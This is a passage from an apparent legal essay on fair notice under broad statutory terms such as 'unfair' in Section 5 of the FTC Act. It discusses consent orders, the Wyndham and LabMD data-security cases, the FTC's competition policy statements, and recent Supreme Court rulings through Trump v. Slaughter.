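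American law is only modestly stricter than European law, even with *Bouie*. In *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001), the Supreme Court let a state abolish an old rule that a death counts as murder only if the victim dies within a year and a day, and apply the change to a man whose victim had lived for fifteen months. Most states that had recently considered the rule had already abandoned it. American and European courts thus both ask whether a careful person could have foreseen the change. The European requirement about the essence of the offense adds a useful limit for broad statutes, because a series of small, foreseeable steps can still end far from the wrong the legislature had in mind.

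### A checklist for a broad term

No court adds these factors up by formula, and a serious weakness on the first can outweigh strength on several others.

- **What people must estimate.** They should be able to judge the law's application from their own conduct and its likely effects, without reconstructing a market or a crime that never existed.
- **Existing meaning.** A term gives better notice if a trade, an older body of law or another statute already uses it in a settled way.
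- **Who must obey.** Courts expect more research from a specialized business than from a member of the public.
- **Penalty for a first violation.** Prison and deportation call for more clarity than an order to stop, and a heavy civil penalty may too.
- **Protected rights.** A law that could deter lawful speech has to be clearer than one that regulates only prices or products.
- **State of mind.** Scienter helps most when the person must know that the conduct is unlawful, or must intend a harm that the law defines.
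- **Earlier elaboration.** A rule, a decision or a direct warning has to come before the conduct, be reasonably clear itself and not conflict with what officials are saying elsewhere.
- **Direction of change.** Narrowing a term surprises nobody who was trying to obey it. Widening it may be acceptable if earlier cases pointed that way.
- **Limits on enforcers.** Officials need criteria that would let someone else check why they pursued one person and left another alone.

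## Consent decrees and guidance as a source of law, 1992 to 2022

Companies have learned how the FTC applies the word "unfair" to computer security mostly from settlements, which legally bind only the companies that signed them. The Commission first accused a company of unfair data security in 2005, but no federal appeals court ruled on whether it had the power to do so until 2015. In the meantime, lawyers advising other companies had to rely on the settlements and a few published guides.

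### How a settlement becomes an order

A consent order usually goes through these steps.

1. The Commission's staff investigate in private. They can demand documents and testimony, and an investigation may last years.
2. If the staff conclude that the company broke the law, the two sides may negotiate a settlement. It consists of a draft complaint, which describes what the company allegedly did wrong, and a proposed order, which sets out what it must do from then on. The company gives up its right to a hearing and an appeal, usually without admitting the allegations.
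3. The commissioners vote. They need only "reason to believe" that the company violated the law.
4. The Commission publishes the complaint, the proposed order and a short analysis, and takes public comments, normally for 30 days.
5. The Commission makes the order final, seeks changes or withdraws from the deal. It usually makes the order final as proposed.

A judge takes part only if the Commission has filed the case in federal court. PYMNTS, a payments news site, calls consent orders the Commission's primary enforcement tool and says companies often settle to avoid litigation costs and damage to their reputations.

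Until 1995 these orders never expired, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which supports businesses in court. The Commission then limited its own orders to 20 years, but orders entered by federal courts still have no end date. According to Bloomberg Law's *The FTC’s 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026), other federal agencies' orders are far shorter. Swift and Vasant (2026) report that in June 2026 the Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told staff to examine whether the 20-year policy still makes sense, though he set no timetable.

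Each day of a continuing violation of a final order can carry a separate penalty. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for allegedly violating a 2011 order, and accepted a new one. In May 2026 its successor, X Corp., asked the Commission to set aside or modify the new order. Budington (2026) objects in *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* that a company should not escape its privacy obligations by changing its name.

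### Fifty settlements

In its early data security cases, the Commission accused companies of deception. In 2002, for example, it settled with the drug maker Eli Lilly, which had promised to keep customers' information private and then revealed the email addresses of people who had signed up for reminders about Prozac.

The Commission could not charge a company with breaking promises it had never made, so in 2005 it turned to the ban on unfair practices. It accused BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of membership stores, of failing to encrypt customers' card data, keeping the data longer than it needed to, and protecting it with default passwords. Thieves had used counterfeit copies of customers' cards to buy millions of dollars' worth of goods. BJ's settled, and the order required it to set up a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal information,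 and to have outsiders assess the program every two years for 20 years.

The Commission announced its fiftieth data security settlement in January 2014. Only two companies, the hotel group Wyndham and a medical laboratory called LabMD, were then fighting the Commission, so well over 90 percent of the companies it had accused had settled. By 2020 it had brought more than 80 data security cases.

A retailer that read the BJ's complaint could learn which lapses worried the commissioners, but not whether any one of them was unlawful, because the Commission alleged that the practices were unfair "taken together". The order was even less informative. Its requirements for BJ's future conduct could go beyond what the law required of everyone else, and "reasonably designed" did not specify what an engineer should install. Settlements also do not show what level of security is good enough, because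 the Commission usually publishes no explanation when it investigates a company and decides not to act.

### A common law made of settlements

The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that these settlements nevertheless worked much like judge-made law. They acknowledged that over fifteen years of privacy enforcement by the Commission had produced hardly any court decisions. But privacy lawyers studied its complaints and orders much as other lawyers study precedents, and advised clients accordingly. The Commission had also been fairly consistent, so a lawyer who knew the old settlements could predict the new ones.

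Solove and Hartzog also thought the settlements had developed as common law does, in small steps from general standards toward more specific rules. The Commission began by holding companies to the explicit promises in their privacy policies. It later objected to misleading website designs, policy changes applied to data that companies had already collected, and a recurring set of security failures. Lawyers could compare the complaints and compile a reasonably detailed list of practices to avoid.

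Critics accepted that lawyers read the settlements but denied that this made the settlements law. In a 2016 paper, Berin Szóka of TechFreedom and Geoffrey Manne of the International Center for Law and Economics, two policy groups skeptical of regulation, called the Commission a "second national legislature". They stressed that investigations are expensive. A company that thinks it would win may still sign a 20-year order because signing is cheaper than fighting or because it fears bad publicity. A settlement signed for those reasons is not evidence of what "unfair" means.

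Gus Hurwitz, another law professor, attacked the comparison with common law in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016). Judges develop common law by deciding disputes that others bring to them. They hear both sides, explain their reasons, and must follow or distinguish earlier decisions. The Commission chooses its own cases and negotiates the outcome, and a company that has settled has no reason to challenge the Commission's theory. A settlement also does not bind the Commission in later cases, so a company that copies every measure in an old order cannot be sure of satisfying the Commission.

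Defenders reply that critics compare the Commission with an ideal. Negligence law also requires reasonable care without listing precautions, and courts have applied it to new technologies for generations. The commissioners publish their allegations and have to defend them to Congress, and any company with a strong case can refuse to sign a consent decree. Solove and Hartzog also pointed out that specific security rules would soon be out of date, whereas a reasonableness standard can follow industry practice as it improves.

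The reply is convincing about reasonableness as a standard, but weaker about the process. Solove and Hartzog were right about how companies behave, which may be all that matters to a lawyer trying to keep a client out of trouble. But common law also corrects mistakes. When the Commission read its powers too broadly or courts read them too narrowly in the early twentieth century, later litigation exposed the problem. In uncontested settlements, the Commission can repeat a doubtful theory fifty times without making a court more likely to accept it.

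### What notice Wyndham was owed

Wyndham was the first company to make a federal appeals court consider the Commission's theory. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card information from more than 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The Commission sued in 2012. It alleged that Wyndham had let hotels store card numbers in readable text and connect to its network without firewalls. The username and password for remote access to one hotel's system were both "micros", after the software's developer.

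In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit considered whether poor data security could be an unfair practice and whether Wyndham had fair notice that its own security might be unlawful. The case was at an early stage, so the judges assumed the Commission's allegations were true.

Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business is itself the victim of a crime. The judges could think of no authority for this, and noted that Wyndham did not claim the attacks were unforeseeable. Wyndham also warned that the Commission would next sue supermarkets that were careless about sweeping up banana peels. The judges answered that a supermarket that left out enough peels for 619,000 customers to fall would hardly deserve immunity.

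Wyndham also argued that Congress would not have needed to pass specific laws on the security of financial, credit and children's data if Section 5 already covered the subject. The court found that those laws had their own uses, because some required the Commission to write rules where Section 5 only allowed it to act, and others relaxed the conditions for doing so.

How much notice Wyndham was owed depended on whether an agency or a court was interpreting the statute. Wyndham said it was entitled to "ascertainable certainty" about which security measures the Commission required, the standard that had saved General Electric from its fine. The Third Circuit explained that courts apply this standard when they defer to an agency's interpretation. An agency may choose any reasonable reading, and its choice may depend on technical expertise or on who is President, so outsiders find it hard to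 predict. A court looks for the best reading, using familiar methods that a company's lawyers can apply themselves.

Wyndham had undermined its own argument by telling the judges seven times that no rule, decision or other document from the Commission deserved deference. The judges accepted this, which meant they would interpret Section 5 themselves. Wyndham was therefore entitled to notice of what the statute meant, but not of how the Commission understood it.

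That left Wyndham with a much weaker claim. Section 5 is a civil law that regulates business, and the case involved no constitutional right such as free speech, so the court said the law would fail only if it was so vague that it amounted to "no rule or standard at all". Companies could tell from the unfairness test that they had to compare the likely harm to consumers with the cost of better security. Some cases would be borderline, but a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. The judges thought this should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham at least after the second attack. They added that the Commission was accusing Wyndham of having no firewalls or encryption at all in important places, rather than weak ones.

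The court went on to consider how much the Commission's own publications had helped. It treated them quite differently from one another.

| Document | What it contained | How much the court thought it helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 2007 guidebook for businesses | Advice to consider encryption, install firewalls and require strong passwords | It could have helped Wyndham foresee liability, though it did not say that Section 5 required any of these measures |
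| Complaints in earlier cases | The security failures that the commissioners thought unfair | They helped, because similar companies could see that the Commission might object to their practices too |
| Consent orders in the same cases | What each company had agreed to do in the future | They were "of little use" for understanding what the law specifically required |

Wyndham objected that the complaints were too vague to show which failures had been decisive. In response, the judges compared its case with a 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor. Every allegation in that complaint closely resembled one against Wyndham, including weak passwords and the failure to limit access between computers. So even if nobody could tell which of CardSystems' failures mattered most, Wyndham had allegedly committed versions of all of them.

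The opinion thus gives some support to Solove and Hartzog on the accusations in a settlement, but not on its terms. In a footnote, the judges said it might be unfair to expect a company in 2008 to have read such documents at all. When they asked how anyone would have known to look, the Commission's lawyer could say only that "a careful general counsel" pays attention to its work. The lawyer could not name an occasion when the Commission had told the public to consult complaints and orders for guidance. This did not help Wyndham, because it had never claimed to be unaware of them.

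The court in *Wyndham* left open whether the company's data security was unfair. No court resolved the question, because Wyndham settled in December 2015 and accepted a 20-year order. The decision therefore did not approve the Commission's data security standards, though it is sometimes read that way.

### Why LabMD's order was unenforceable

LabMD, a small company that tested samples for cancer, had a more sympathetic case. Around 2005, someone violated company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. The manager's documents folder was open to other LimeWire users, and for about ten months in 2007 and 2008 it contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people.

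Tiversa, a data security firm, found and downloaded the file. It then tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading across file-sharing networks. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the Commission to get the file. The Commission issued a complaint against LabMD in 2013.

The administrative judge who heard the evidence dismissed the case because the Commission's lawyers had not shown that LabMD's security had caused substantial injury or was likely to. The commissioners reversed the decision in 2016, holding that the disclosure itself harmed people's privacy and that leaving the file exposed was likely to cause substantial injury. The Commission itself had issued the complaint and had earlier refused to dismiss it. LabMD had stopped operating by this time, but the Commission ordered it to maintain a "reasonably designed" security program until at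 least 2036.

LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta. Writing for the court in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligent security was an unfair practice, but threw out the order because it required the company to replace its whole security program with one that met an unspecified standard of reasonableness. The order did not prohibit any particular practice.

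Judge Tjoflat explained the problem by imagining what would happen if the Commission tried to enforce such a command in court.

1. The Commission claims that LabMD's program is not reasonably designed because it lacks a certain measure, "x".
2. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x. The Commission's equally qualified expert says that it does.
3. Nothing in the order mentions x, so the judge has no way to decide which expert has read it correctly. The Commission therefore cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, as it must.
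4. If the judge orders LabMD to adopt x anyway, the judge has rewritten the order at a hearing about whether LabMD broke it. The Commission can come back later to demand y, and then z, until the court is in effect managing LabMD's business.

Vagueness mattered more here than in *Wyndham* because a company that violated an order in 2018 could owe up to $41,484 for each violation or each day. Tjoflat noted that punishing a company for breaking an imprecise order might deny it due process.

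This makes the two decisions easier to reconcile. The Third Circuit allowed the Commission to bring a case under a loose cost-benefit standard, and a first violation normally carries no civil penalty. That is fair only if the order that follows is more specific than the statute, because violating the order can lead to large civil penalties. An order that repeats "be reasonable" exposes the company to those penalties without giving it any new guidance. The Supreme Court had insisted on similar precision for the order in *Grinnell*.

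The courts disagreed about what makes a practice unfair. The Third Circuit allowed that the three conditions in the unfairness test might not be the only requirements, but it either rejected each additional requirement Wyndham proposed or found it satisfied. Tjoflat added the requirement that a practice that injures consumers must also violate a well-established policy found in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. He took this from the Commission's 1980 statement, but it is hard to reconcile with the 1994 amendment, which reduced public policy to supporting evidence. It did not affect the result, because he found a suitable policy in the law of negligence.

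The *LabMD* ruling put many other orders at risk, because the Commission had used nearly the same wording in its data security settlements for years. The Commission began writing more detailed orders. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, said that the new orders required specific safeguards, such as yearly employee training, access controls, encryption and systems for installing software updates. They also held outside assessors to stricter standards and required a senior executive to certify each year that the company was complying. Smith named *LabMD* as one reason for the changes.

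A later proposed order against Illuminate, an education technology company, follows this approach. As Inside Privacy describes it, Illuminate would have to delete personal information it does not need, publish a schedule for how long it keeps the rest, get periodic outside assessments, and have its chief information security officer certify compliance every year. The order would last ten years instead of twenty.

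Other companies benefit from the extra detail, since they can now see what the Commission considers a sound program. But a list of safeguards written for one year's technology may be out of date long before the order ends, which was one reason for preferring the word "reasonable". Other companies also still can't tell from a detailed order which of its terms the statute requires them to follow.

According to the law firm Kelley Drye (2026), Ferguson told the Senate in April 2026 that the FTC still relied heavily on Section 5 in data security cases, but that it was "not the ideally suited tool" for the modern data economy. He urged Congress to keep working on a national privacy law. The agency that had developed the term's meaning was now asking Congress for a more definite law, 21 years after the BJ's settlement.

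### Two policy statements on competition

The Commission has also used settlements to fill in "unfair methods of competition", the older half of Section 5. This has worked well for invitations to collude. In 1992 the Commission settled with Quality Trailer Products, which had invited a competitor to fix the prices of trailer axles. As with Zito's offer, there was no agreement to challenge under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and a small firm's failed invitation would rarely count as attempted monopolization, so the Commission relied on Section 5. It has since brought similar cases against U-Haul and others. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) describes unaccepted invitations to collude as perhaps the most widely recognized violation of Section 5 that the antitrust laws do not cover.

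The Chamber is a business lobby that wants the Commission's powers kept narrow, so its acceptance of this line of cases is good evidence that settlements can produce a stable rule. The rule was also narrow and closely resembled an existing offense, which helped. Executives already knew that they could not fix prices, so they only had to learn that inviting a competitor to do so was also illegal.

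The Commission did much worse when it tried more ambitious theories and companies resisted. Between 1980 and 1984, federal appeals courts rejected three of its attempts to condemn conduct under Section 5 alone, in cases about lumber pricing, airline schedules and gasoline additives. Among other reasons, judges said that the Commission had no clear way to tell proper conduct from improper, and that businesses could not know how to comply. These defeats show why a settlement is poor evidence that a new theory is sound, though the settled cases may have been stronger, since companies are more likely to fight weak ones.

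The Commission issued its first general guidance on the phrase in 2015, 101 years after Congress enacted it. In 2022, a new majority replaced that guidance with a statement that took nearly the opposite position.

| Subject | 2015 statement | 2022 statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and vote | One page, adopted 4 to 1 with support from both parties | 16 pages, adopted 3 to 1 along party lines |
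| Main concern | Consumer welfare, under an analysis similar to the rule of reason | Conduct that is, for example, "coercive", "exploitative" or "abusive" and tends to harm competitive conditions |
| Proof of harm | Harm to competition, or likely harm | A tendency to cause harm, with less proof needed if the conduct is plainly unfair |
| Business justifications | The Commission takes them into account | The company must prove them, and they count for less the more unfair the conduct is |
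| Relation to other antitrust laws | The Commission is less likely to use Section 5 alone if those laws are sufficient | Section 5 reaches well beyond those laws |

The 2015 statement was too short to settle much. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen agreed with its principles but voted against it because it gave no examples of lawful and unlawful conduct and left unclear how an analysis "similar to the rule of reason" would differ from the rule of reason itself. According to the Chamber, the Commission never brought a case that relied on the statement, although the Chamber's footnotes list three invitation-to-collude cases from the year after the Commission adopted it.

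In July 2021, less than a month after Lina Khan became chair, the Commission withdrew its 2015 statement without first asking for public comment. The FTC (2021) said that the old policy had constrained its use of Section 5, which Congress had meant to reach beyond the Sherman Act. The new majority later called the 2015 approach "an abdication of the Commission’s statutory mandate" (quoted by the law firm Davis Polk).

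Khan relies on the history of the 1914 Act in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*, and that history supports her view of the law's reach. But she also cites a Senate committee's 1913 complaint that Sherman Act cases had become "impossible to predict". That part of the history does not support the 2022 statement, because words such as "exploitative" leave a company guessing as much as "unfair" does. They also resemble the moral vocabulary that the Commission dropped from its test for unfair practices in 1980.

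Commissioner Christine Wilson's dissent identified another problem. The 2022 statement allowed the Commission to consider the combined effect of a company's conduct and other companies' conduct, so a company might break the law by doing something harmless on its own if enough other firms were doing it too. This could make economic sense, since many small restraints can add up to a large one, but it gives companies poor notice because they cannot judge their own conduct without knowing what everyone else in the market is doing.

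The 1980 statement on unfair practices lasted partly because it had unanimous support, which neither competition statement had. Companies could plan around the 2015 version for about six years before it was withdrawn.

The 2022 statement was still in effect in April 2026, although the commissioners who wrote it no longer held a majority. The Chamber remarked that month that the current commissioners probably did not agree with it. The Commission had also tried to turn its broad reading into a binding rule against agreements that stop employees from going to work for competitors. Courts blocked the rule, and the Commission dropped its appeals in 2025 under new leaders.

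They kept the underlying idea, though. The law firm Proskauer reports that the Commission moved to stop Rollins, the pest control company that owns Orkin, from enforcing such agreements against more than 18,000 employees, and sent warning letters to other companies in the industry. One commissioner, Mark Meador, wants to use the power over unfair methods more ambitiously, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*. The Chamber would prefer the Commission to publish guidance on one practice at a time, after public comment, explaining which facts would lead it to act. Companies could use such guidance more easily than either general statement, but a later majority could withdraw it just as quickly.

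## Who may fill in a broad statute after the Supreme Court's recent rulings

In 2024 the FTC issued a binding rule that nearly all non-compete agreements were "unfair methods of competition." The rule would have banned these contracts, which stop employees from leaving to work for a competitor. A federal judge in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. The FTC has since challenged such agreements one company at a time, as it did with Rollins.

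Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, points out that the judge relied on statutes rather than the Constitution. In 1975 Congress had expressly let the FTC write rules against unfair or deceptive practices. For unfair methods of competition, the FTC had only a short 1914 clause allowing it to make rules to carry out the FTC Act. A federal appeals court decided in 1973 that this clause covered binding rules, but the Texas judge thought it covered only rules about the agency's own procedures. The judge also found the ban broader than the FTC's evidence could justify. The rule therefore failed without a ruling on when a non-compete agreement is unfair.

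### Courts decide what the words mean

A few months earlier, the FTC could have asked the judge to defer to its view of its powers. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. Hurwitz (2014), in *Chevron and the Limits of Administrative Antitrust*, argued that "unfair methods of competition" was an ideal candidate for this deference because Congress had left the phrase open on purpose, though he did not want the FTC to have so much power. Antitrust lawyers generally assumed that *Chevron* did not apply to the phrase, and for thirty years the FTC had followed the courts' interpretations instead.

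The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), two months after the FTC issued its non-compete rule. The Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies act, which requires reviewing judges to "decide all relevant questions of law". The Act requires judges to defer to agencies on facts and policy, but not on what statutes mean.

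Judges may still learn from an agency's view, and they can give it more weight if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since. These factors would help the FTC little in a dispute about unfair methods of competition, since its 2022 statement nearly reversed the one from 2015.

The Supreme Court described several ways Congress can still leave choices to an agency. A statute can direct the agency to define a term, as one nuclear safety law does with "substantial safety hazard". It can also authorize the agency to fill in the details of a program, or limit the agency only with a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then decide how far the agency's discretion extends and whether it reasoned properly within those limits.

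A drafter who wants an agency to elaborate on a broad term should therefore say so in the statute. If the statute only bans "unfair" conduct and names an agency to enforce the ban, a judge may conclude that Congress left the word for courts to interpret. The agency could still bring cases, but its published views on how they should be decided would be little more than informed opinions.

*Loper Bright* may also have reduced the warning that companies can demand. Under *Wyndham*, they can insist on "ascertainable certainty" only where courts defer to an agency. Federal judges now interpret statutes for themselves, so companies will usually get the weaker protection that Wyndham got. They have a better argument for "ascertainable certainty" if Congress has explicitly left the choice to the agency, because the agency's decision, rather than a judge's best reading, then settles what they must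 do.

### How much Congress may leave open

The nondelegation doctrine limits how much of this choice Congress can give away. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power, and courts have rarely found one missing. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a law that makes telephone and other communications carriers pay into a fund for programs such as cheaper telephone service for low-income people. The FCC decides how much they pay. The law sets no rate or maximum, but requires the payments to be "sufficient" to support the programs.

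The Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum, because the FCC may not collect more than the program needs. Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, and it must give more guidance when it grants more power. Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that the payments were a tax and that Congress therefore had to set a rate or a cap itself.

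The Court has struck down federal laws for lack of an intelligible principle only twice, both times in 1935. One of those laws, at issue in *Schechter Poultry*, let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries. The Court contrasted the codes with the FTC Act, under which commissioners decided what was unfair in particular cases after hearing evidence. A broad term has been safer when an agency applies it case by case than when the President uses it to approve a code for a whole industry.

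Several justices seemed ready for a stricter test in 2019, but the effort to adopt one has lost momentum. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026), in *Federal Administrative Law Cases and Materials*, suggest that this is either because nobody has found a workable replacement for the current test or, more likely, because *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine have already met many of the justices' concerns.

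Under the major questions doctrine, courts presume that Congress does not use unclear language to give an agency power over matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to reject measures such as a nationwide ban on evictions and a plan to forgive student loans. Unlike the nondelegation doctrine, it allows Congress to grant such power by doing so clearly.

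In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 emergency law does not authorize any tariffs. The law lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump had relied on those words to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, at one point bringing the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145 percent.

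Only three of the six, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The law lists many things the President may do, but tariffs are not among them, and the government could not identify another statute in which "regulate" includes the power to tax. Majorities have relied on the doctrine in earlier cases, so the split leaves more doubt about when courts need it than about whether it exists.

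Roberts also found it telling that no President had used the law to impose tariffs in the half century since it passed. This reasoning fits poorly with broad statutes, because Congress leaves a term open partly to cover problems that have not yet arisen. If an agency waits decades before using a broad power, a judge may take the delay as evidence that Congress never granted it. The FTC had hardly ever written binding rules about competition before 2024, so a court could have used the same argument against the non-compete rule.

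A new law can reduce this risk by naming the most important things the agency may regulate, even if it leaves the details open. The risk is also smaller if Congress leaves broad terms for courts to interpret, as judges do with "monopolize" in lawsuits, because then no agency is claiming the power to write rules for the economy.

Together, these rulings create a problem for fair notice. A binding rule gives companies the most advance notice, but it is also open to attack on the most grounds. Opponents can dispute whether Congress authorized rules at all, whether it spoke clearly enough for a rule of that size, and whether the agency reasoned well. The FTC needed only its old power to bring a case against one company when it pursued Rollins, but employers in other industries learned much less from that case than they would have from the rule.

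### Penalties and juries

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) affects who applies a broad term when the government seeks money as punishment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused George Jarkesy and an investment firm of lying to investors about their strategy, the value of their funds and who audited them. According to the opinion, which Hickman and colleagues excerpt, Congress in 2010 let the SEC choose whether to sue in court or hear such cases itself. The SEC heard this case itself and imposed a $300,000 penalty in 2020.

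The Supreme Court held that Jarkesy and the firm were entitled to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in federal cases of the kind common-law courts once heard. The type of penalty was "all but dispositive" because it was meant to punish and deter rather than compensate anyone. The accusation also closely resembled common-law fraud.

The decision changes little for the FTC, which already has to go to court to collect civil penalties. It matters more for a new law that would let an agency impose penalties in its own hearings. Such a law might survive if the offense did not derive from the common law, because the Court left in place a 1977 decision that allowed an agency to fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury. But a drafter who chose a familiar word such as "fraud" to give people better notice would also make it more likely that a jury had to hear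 the case.

Juries do little to clarify a broad term because they usually announce a verdict without giving reasons. The next company learns who lost but not which fact mattered. An agency that decides a case, by contrast, normally publishes an opinion. If juries decide more cases, companies will have to look for the law's meaning in judges' instructions and in appeals.

### Who controls the commissioners

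The Supreme Court's rulings up to early 2026 limited what agencies could do with broad terms. *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, changed who controls the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that has done the most to fill in the meaning of "unfair".

Congress designed the FTC in 1914 to be partly independent of the President. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The statute let the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without claiming any of these grounds. Humphrey died during the lawsuit, so the case became *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limit on removal, reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative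 and partly judicial.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". Slaughter sued and won in the trial court. The Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who must be able to remove subordinates to be responsible for how they use it. He relied heavily on the first Congress, which in 1789 accepted that the President could dismiss department heads. In his view, the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in its own hearings and sues companies in court. He called the power to "flesh out" broad statutes through discretionary decisions "executive through and through". He wrote that the Court was overruling anything that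 was left of *Humphrey's*.

The Court held that the President may remove FTC commissioners at will. It did not abolish the FTC or reduce its powers, and it left open whether the ruling applies to judges on specialized bodies such as the Tax Court. In a separate decision the same day, it upheld the job protection of the Federal Reserve's governors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that dozens of other agencies have similar limits on removal, which now look precarious.

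### The remark about unfair practices

While listing the FTC's executive powers, Roberts mentioned its task of defining "the startlingly abstract idea" of unfair or deceptive practices. Lawyers noticed the phrase at once, but it was a passing remark that did not affect the result. The case was about whether the President could fire Slaughter, not whether Congress had given the FTC too much discretion or companies too little warning.

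Justice Gorsuch went further in a concurrence that no other justice joined. He wrote that agencies often act "with hardly any statutory guidance", citing as an example the FTC's "startling" power to define and prosecute unfair or deceptive practices.

Law professor Jeff Sovern discussed this difference the next day in Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *SCOTUS*. He thought Gorsuch's version suggested that Congress might not be able to give the FTC such power, but he did not read the majority opinion that way. He also regretted that neither opinion acknowledged the guidance Congress provided in Section 45(n), the three-part unfairness test.

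Sovern's point is strong under current law. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court read "sufficient" together with the rest of the statute, and section 45(n) gives the FTC at least as much direction as that word gives the FCC. But section 45(n) covers only "unfair" practices. Congress has not defined "deceptive", although that word has a more familiar meaning. It has also set no comparable test for "unfair methods of competition", so that phrase is easier to challenge.

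Consumer Finance Monitor doubts that 45(n) would satisfy Gorsuch, who may object to any agency deciding what business conduct is illegal. It suggests that as many as six justices could be moving toward his position. That is unlikely for now, since Roberts, Barrett and Justice Brett Kavanaugh had all joined Kagan's opinion in *Consumers' Research* a year earlier. Kavanaugh had also written separately that broad delegations to independent agencies worried him because no elected official controlled those agencies. He proposed either applying a stricter test to them or letting the President remove their leaders. *Slaughter* let the President remove them, so Kavanaugh now has less reason to want a stricter test.

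Gorsuch drew the opposite conclusion from the same change. He argued that Congress may have given the FTC and similar agencies so much power only because it expected them to be somewhat independent, and that the President now controls all of it, including their power to judge disputes in-house. Congress would struggle to take the power back, because a President could veto the attempt and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Gorsuch therefore wanted the courts to enforce the nondelegation, major questions and vagueness doctrines more strictly. If a majority of the Court ever agreed, a new statute would need far more detail than Section 5 had in 1914.

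### Accountability or stability

The majority in *Slaughter* thought presidential control would make agencies more accountable. This argument is especially strong for a broad statute, because the agency decides questions the legislature left open, such as what "unfair" means, and voters should know whom to blame for the choice. Roberts added that independence had never freed agencies from politics and had often just made them more responsive to Congress.

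Justice Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, answered that the Constitution also values stability and impartiality. She pointed out that Congress had created similar commissions since 1887, with the cooperation of Presidents from both parties. In 1914 members of Congress wanted the FTC to have "a continuous policy" that would not change with each new President. Companies and ordinary people had since arranged their affairs on the understanding that some decisions would depend on expertise and law, not just on who held office. On this view, presidential control gives companies less notice of what the law requires, because an agency's guidance may no longer hold after the next election.

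The FTC's record supports neither side completely. Independence did not keep its guidance stable, since a new majority withdrew the 2015 competition statement within six months of President Biden's inauguration. Sotomayor herself cited the changes in FTC priorities under the last several Presidents as proof that the agency already responded to elections.

But unanimous agreement, which helped the 1980 statement on unfairness last, means less if the President can remove everyone who might disagree. When the Court decided *Slaughter*, only two commissioners were left, both Republicans. A commission with no opposing members is also less likely to publish dissents like Commissioner Wilson's, which alerted companies to a risk in the 2022 competition statement.

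Earlier rulings limit how much an agency's reversals can undermine fair notice. The protection against retroactive changes that broadcasters won in *FCC v. Fox* should extend to other companies. After *Loper Bright*, judges will also give little weight to a new interpretation that contradicts the old one. A company caught by a reversal will therefore often have a good defense against penalties for past conduct. But it still cannot safely base a ten-year plan on guidance that the next President's appointees may withdraw, such as the statement on AI accuracy that the FTC proposed in 2026.

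The greater danger is to the other purpose of fair notice, restraining the people who enforce the law. Gorsuch described a business out of favor with the White House that might survive an FCC investigation, only to face an FTC rule against one of its longstanding practices or prosecution for a new crime defined by the SEC. A broad term makes this easier because officials can find some basis for a case against almost anyone. Voters can judge a published rule, but they seldom learn why an agency investigated one company and ignored its competitor. The accountability argument is therefore much more convincing for rules and guidance than for the choice of whom to pursue.

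Congress can still slow an agency down through procedural rules, and the Supreme Court has never questioned general ones such as those in the Administrative Procedure Act. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. But an agency that needs broad agreement may be unable to act quickly, or at all, and a President who wanted it to do nothing could leave seats empty.

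### States and courts

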